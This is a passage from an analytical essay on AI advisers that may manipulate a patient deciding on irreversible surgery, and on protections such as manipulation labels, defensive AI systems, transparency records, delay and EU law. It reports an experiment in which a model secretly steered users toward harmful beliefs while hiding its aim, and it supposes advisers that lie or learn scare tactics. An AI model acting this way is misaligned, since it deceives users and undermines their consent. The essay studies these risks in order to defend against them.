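These sources also disagree about what counts as manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues include open appeals to guilt. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scores how manipulative AI models are towards simulated users, defines manipulation as covert. On that definition, "You're leaving already?" might not count, because the user can see what the message is meant to do. Hackenburg and colleagues speak of persuasion throughout, although their participants often changed their minds after hearing false claims. The International AI Safety Report discusses "influence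 and manipulation" together as a malicious use of AI, and treats risks to human autonomy separately as a systemic risk. A political campaign that sets out to mislead voters fits the first category. An adviser that learned to frighten patients because they then accepted its advice more often would be harder to place, since nobody may have intended any harm.

Regret comes closest to measuring what the theories are about, but it can be wrong in both directions. Mara may bitterly regret freely accepting a good operation that happens to fail, and she may have no regrets about one she accepted because of a lie she never discovered.

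A better test would be to tell people how an adviser influenced them and then let them decide again. In the investment experiment, the researchers could have told participants that the AI's ranking had been assigned in advance, and then asked for a third ranking. If most of those who had moved towards the AI's ranking moved back, that would suggest they did not accept how it had changed their minds. On Christman's theory, this would count against calling the second ranking their own. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that participants had responded sensibly to what they knew at each stage, and so had been in control of all three rankings. For a decision about irreversible surgery, researchers would have to run the test before the operation.

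## Consent and safeguards for major decisions

The surgeon needs Mara's valid consent before he operates. He needs conditions for valid consent that he can apply in a consulting room, because he can't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of autonomy or for researchers to build a reliable lie detector.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the best-known set of conditions for autonomous consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, the 1986 book they wrote with Nancy King. In their account, a patient consents autonomously if she authorises the treatment intentionally, with understanding, and without influences that control her decision. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp require a substantial amount of both, because nobody has either perfectly.

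### Consenting on advice she can't verify

Mara easily meets the condition of intention, because she knows that the form permits an operation and signs it on purpose.

Consent also requires understanding, which is harder to confirm. A patient considering an operation doesn't need a surgeon's knowledge, but she does need to understand that the operation is irreversible, what her alternatives are and how likely it is to help. The surgeon can explain most of this, but suppose an AI adviser tells her that the operation has a 60% chance of helping. She understands her chances if that figure is honest and accurate but not if it is a lie, and because she can't tell which it is, she can meet the requirement without being able to find out that she has.

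She could consent on more modest terms: "An adviser I can't check told me 60%. It may be mistaken or lying, and I accept that risk." Her statement would be true whether or not the adviser lied, and many patients trust their surgeons on similar terms. But her understanding would still be limited if she had no idea how likely the adviser was to lie.

On control, Faden and Beauchamp hold that persuasion never controls a decision, coercion always does, and manipulation may, depending on how hard it is to resist. Mara can hardly resist a lie she has no reason to doubt, so a decision changed by such a lie fails this condition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely think manipulation undermines valid consent but agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Mara's consent after hearing only "90% survive" is therefore a disputed case.

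The surgeon may not know what the adviser told Mara. If he relies on her signed form, he has followed the hospital's rules. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish consent in this institutional sense from autonomous authorisation, and a patient can give one without the other. Asking Mara to explain in her own words why she wants the operation is a better check than the form alone. If she mentions a 60% chance and he would have said 30%, they will discover the disagreement before she signs.

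### Consenting to the adviser

When Mara consents to being advised by this system about her operation, she lets whoever runs the system read her records, predict her reactions and try to influence her. She could consent to the operation without having agreed to this influence, for example if the clinic sent the adviser's messages under a nurse's name.

Consent to the adviser is easier to get right, because Mara can understand most of the relevant facts. She can ask who pays for it, whether its developer rewarded it for acceptances, and whether it adapts its wording to her. She can also set terms for how it treats her. Some people want an adviser that pushes them when they dither, and daily reminders are much easier to defend if Mara has asked for them. Asking for reminders wouldn't permit the adviser to lie about her chances, since she wanted help with the decision.

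She should settle these terms before the adviser recommends anything, because after three weeks of conversation it may have taught her to approve of its methods. She should also be able to withdraw without losing her place on the surgeon's list.

### What the proposed protections could do

| Protection | Does it help Mara check honesty? | Does it protect her choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the adviser's model, instructions and unedited output | Partly, because it exposes instructions but not aims learned in training | Only if somebody reads the record and acts on it |
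| A second AI system that annotates the advice | Yes, if she has better reason to trust the second system | Yes, if the notes arrive before she decides |
| An adviser that asks questions instead of steering | No | Yes, on questions about her own values |
| Labels on manipulative tactics | Only if the labels are accurate | Yes, in one experiment |
| An independent second opinion | Partly | Yes |
| A waiting period | No | Against pressure, but not against false beliefs |
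| A reversible first step | Hardly | Yes |
| A signed consent form | No | No, it only documents the choice |

Tarsney wants AI-generated content to carry a record of the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full, unedited output, which he calls extreme transparency. For Mara, the prompt is probably the most useful part. If the clinic had told the adviser to recommend surgery whenever possible, she could see the problem without medical training. She could use the model's version to find out whether auditors had examined the system she is using, and the unedited output to check whether the clinic had deleted a warning.

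But if the adviser learned in training to frighten patients, its prompt might look innocent. Enforcement is also difficult. Tarsney doubts that a hidden watermark could store so much information in a short text, and prefers that developers keep records of what their models produce. Keeping such records also becomes much harder once powerful models are widely available outside the companies that built them.

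He also proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that add context to what other AI systems write. Such a system might add a note to Mara's recommendation saying, "This leaves out a trial of patients your age." Developers could train it by rewarding notes that move people towards the conclusions they reach after long inquiry. As evidence that this is feasible, Tarsney cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

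Tarsney argues that a defensive system could protect people even from a more capable adviser. The defensive system only has to give Mara relevant information and let her think, whereas a misleading adviser has to keep that information from her. As with debate between AI systems, this advantage disappears when the dispute depends on something Mara can't check. Tarsney accepts that the advantage is not absolute and that a hostile system might need to deceive people only once or twice. In Mara's case, once would be enough. She would also need a reason to trust the defensive system, and she is more likely to have one if a non-profit runs it than if the clinic does.

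### An adviser that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, proposes AI advisers that behave like a good philosophy tutor. A tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject, but doesn't try to convert her to his own view, which she may never learn. Koralus thinks that we naturally aim for judgements that would survive an appropriate range of further questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium". If a question helps someone reach this state, the resulting view is their own, even if an AI system asked the question.

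Such an adviser might ask Mara how much she would mind a failed operation, what she would do with another six months, and whether she would still accept the operation if her chance were 45%. These questions are useful because she knows the answers better than anyone. But she can't work out by reflection whether her chance is 30% or 60%, so somebody still has to give her the evidence.

Questions can also steer people. In Koralus's example, a hurried customer of a food delivery service would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. The service asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" and the customer, afraid of missing out, orders something else. Similarly, "Have you thought about losing your independence?" could be a fair question or a scare tactic, depending on the adviser.

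Koralus therefore requires the system to seek the truth and to be trustworthy enough that users don't have to second-guess it, but Mara can't check whether a system meets these requirements. Koralus's requirement that users own and control their advisers is more practical, because she could bring her own adviser to the clinic instead of using one the clinic had configured.

He cites an experiment as an early sign that his goal is realistic. In it, conversations with an AI lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But that AI argued against people's beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about an adviser that mainly asks questions.

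### Labels on manipulative messages

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat window that exposes manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer people towards a harmful belief. Participants rated how true that belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after sending seven to ten messages.

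After the model's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants with the labels moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those without. The labels also lowered people's opinion of the adviser's ethics and, to a smaller extent, their intention to act on its advice. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their judgements, so the labels don't seem to have left people unsure what to think.

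This is the best evidence for any of the new proposals, but the labels came from a plan the model had to make before each reply, covering which tactic to use and which hidden aim to serve. Mara's labels would lack that advantage, since outsiders would usually have only the text. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, it barely agreed with two human readers (0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The readers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), which is unsurprising given how much philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

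All the participants talked to a manipulative adviser, so we can't tell how labels would affect people who were getting good advice. The opening notice alone might have made the participants discount whatever advice followed. If a mistaken label had the same effect on Mara, she might refuse an operation that would help her.

People shown the labels showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the adviser's motives in fewer than 5%. These figures probably understate their reaction to the labels, because roughly three in eight of the messages were sent before the notice appeared. People who argued with the content of the advice tended to move slightly less towards the harmful belief, though this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

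Smith and colleagues warn that labels could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they should leave. They also cite earlier research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning of a reason to distrust it. Mara might feel this pressure if her surgeon told her he earned money from each operation, because refusing could then look like an accusation.

### Second opinions, delay and a reversible step

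A second opinion helps most if its errors are independent of the adviser's. The surgeon should therefore examine Mara and write down his own estimate before he sees the adviser's. If the estimates differ widely, she has a reason to investigate, though she still won't know whether the adviser lied or one of them made a mistake.

Waiting gives her time to get that opinion and may let the effect of any pressure wear off. But if the adviser lied about her chances, she may believe the lie just as firmly two weeks later. Waiting could make things worse if the adviser messaged her every morning, so the adviser should have to stay silent unless she contacts it.

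Delay is most useful when the surgeon requires a second yes at the end. CelestAI, the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, needed only one yes, so a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each day would have about a 97% chance of doing so within ten years. If she had to say yes again two weeks later, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in, her chance of agreeing within ten years would be less than 0.4%. This assumes the two lapses are independent, which they wouldn't be if CelestAI kept up the pressure in between.

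A reversible first step could protect Mara even from a lie she never discovers. Suppose an injection imitates the operation's effect for a few days. It brings relief to 90% of the patients the operation would help and 30% of those it would not. Mara decides to have the operation only if the injection brings her relief. As before, a successful operation would leave her better off by an amount B, and an unsuccessful one would leave her worse off by the same amount.

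| | Adviser says 60%, and the true chance is 60% | Adviser says 60%, but the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the operation at once | Expected gain of 0.2B | Expected loss of 0.4B |
| Tries the injection first | Expected gain of 0.42B | Expected gain of 0.06B |

If the injection works, her chance of benefiting is 82% if the adviser told the truth and 56% if it lied, so she should accept in both cases. If the injection fails, the chances are 18% and 6% respectively, so she should refuse in both cases. Her decision now depends on the result of the injection, not on the adviser's figure.

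She learns little about the adviser's honesty. If she thought there was a 10% chance that it had lied in this way, a failed injection would raise that only to about 15%. She also needs accurate error rates for the injection from somebody other than the adviser. An adviser that can choose the test can choose one that produces more acceptances, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Many operations have no such trial, and in an emergency there may be no time for one.

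### What the law prohibits and developers promise

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

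The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, sets out four conditions that must all hold:

- someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A useless, irreversible operation would surely count as significant harm. But if the adviser frightened only patients whom surgery would help, the ban would probably not apply, even though the adviser had steered them. Article 5 therefore protects Mara's health better than her autonomy.

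According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The ban would then cover an AI adviser that learned scare tactics in training, although a clinic's lawyers could dispute this by pointing to the word "purposefully" in the Act. The same analysis describes the banned practices as ones that manipulate people without their noticing, so open nagging might be legal.

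The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on these bans (Pingen 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). In discussing a related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion". A true statement such as "90% survive" might well qualify.

In 2025 Sunstein proposed a broader right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to AI, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", the practice of deliberately making something difficult so that people won't do it. A clinic would be using sludge if Mara could accept the operation with one tap but had to telephone three departments to cancel it. She could not yet rely on this right in court, because it is only a proposal.

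Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both call for honesty and respect for users' autonomy, and both reject manipulation. Mara can use these documents as a standard for criticising the companies, but they describe intentions and don't show whether the models meet them. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found a small share in which users seemed to have acted against their own values.

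A promise about a model's normal behaviour also may not cover what the model does under a clinic's instructions. In the labelling experiment, a commercially available model followed instructions to steer people towards harmful beliefs and hide its aim. The experiment didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so somebody would have to test those separately. A test of the adviser with the clinic's actual instructions would be more useful to Mara than either document.

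### Protection she did not ask for

Protections can also be paternalistic. A clinic could stop its AI system from discussing surgery with any patient, or just with those the clinic considers vulnerable. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) reject both approaches for AI systems that speak to people in a caring, human-like way. Uniform restrictions take help away from people who benefit from it, and may drive them to systems with fewer safeguards. Restrictions on certain groups miss vulnerable people outside those groups, and serve as an excuse to override what people in them say they need.

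If the clinic labelled Mara "anxious" and hid the riskier treatments from her, it would be making part of her decision for her. Xu and colleagues propose that the system instead respond to signs of trouble in the conversation, such as Mara handing over a major choice, and then let its assessment of her expire. They argue for this approach but give no data on how well it works.

Tarsney calls his proposals "minimal paternalism" because they add information to the advice rather than ban it. A compulsory wait is more intrusive, since it can mean two more weeks of pain for a patient who made up her mind long ago.

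The opposite objection is that Mara's signature proves little if the adviser shaped her wish to sign. Xu and colleagues argue that apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. Someone under pressure may state her decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may feel content. They would look at how Mara decided, including whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed.

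This claim is right about influence but too strong about consent. Mara's signature is some evidence that she knew she was agreeing to surgery and had not refused. Xu and colleagues also say that an AI system should never treat agreement as authorisation. That is a sensible rule for an adviser that could book the operation itself, but the surgeon could never operate without accepting somebody's agreement.

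Once the adviser has started to influence Mara, her surgeon may override what she really wants if he doubts her consent, or act on the adviser's influence if he accepts it. She can avoid much of this problem by choosing her protections in advance. If, before first talking to the adviser, she waives the waiting period, the surgeon has good reason to respect that. He has less reason to if she signs the waiver on the day the adviser urges her to hurry. Choosing in advance won't help someone who has relied on the same adviser for years, because it has already influenced them. They might do better to discuss their choice of protections with a friend who doesn't use it.

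### A sequence for the operation case

If the operation isn't urgent, Mara could combine the protections in this order:

1. Before the adviser recommends anything, she writes down her estimate of 30%, her threshold of 50% and what she would count as a success. She also decides how long she wants to wait and when the adviser may contact her.
2. She asks for the adviser's instructions and exact version, and finds out who gains if she accepts.
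3. The adviser gives its estimate, the trials behind it, and both the survival and the fatality figures. It also asks about her priorities.
4. A surgeon who earns nothing from the operation examines her and writes down his estimate before seeing the adviser's. He also tells her how often the injection misleads.
5. She tries the injection and refuses the operation if it doesn't work.
6. If it works, she waits two weeks without hearing from the adviser. The surgeon then asks her to decide afresh and explain her reasons.

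She can use her notes from the first step to see whether her values have shifted as well as her estimate. If she now says she would accept at 35%, she can ask what changed her mind. She may have learned that recovery is easier than she thought, or she may just be more frightened than before.

Even after all this, Mara won't know whether the adviser believed its own figure, or whether the adviser and the surgeon relied on the same flawed research, which could include the studies of the injection. If she had used the adviser for smaller decisions before, it might have influenced the threshold she wrote down at the start. The injection makes the adviser's honesty about the 60% matter much less, since she would make the same decision at 30%. But it doesn't protect her from a flaw in the shared research or from any influence the adviser had on her threshold.
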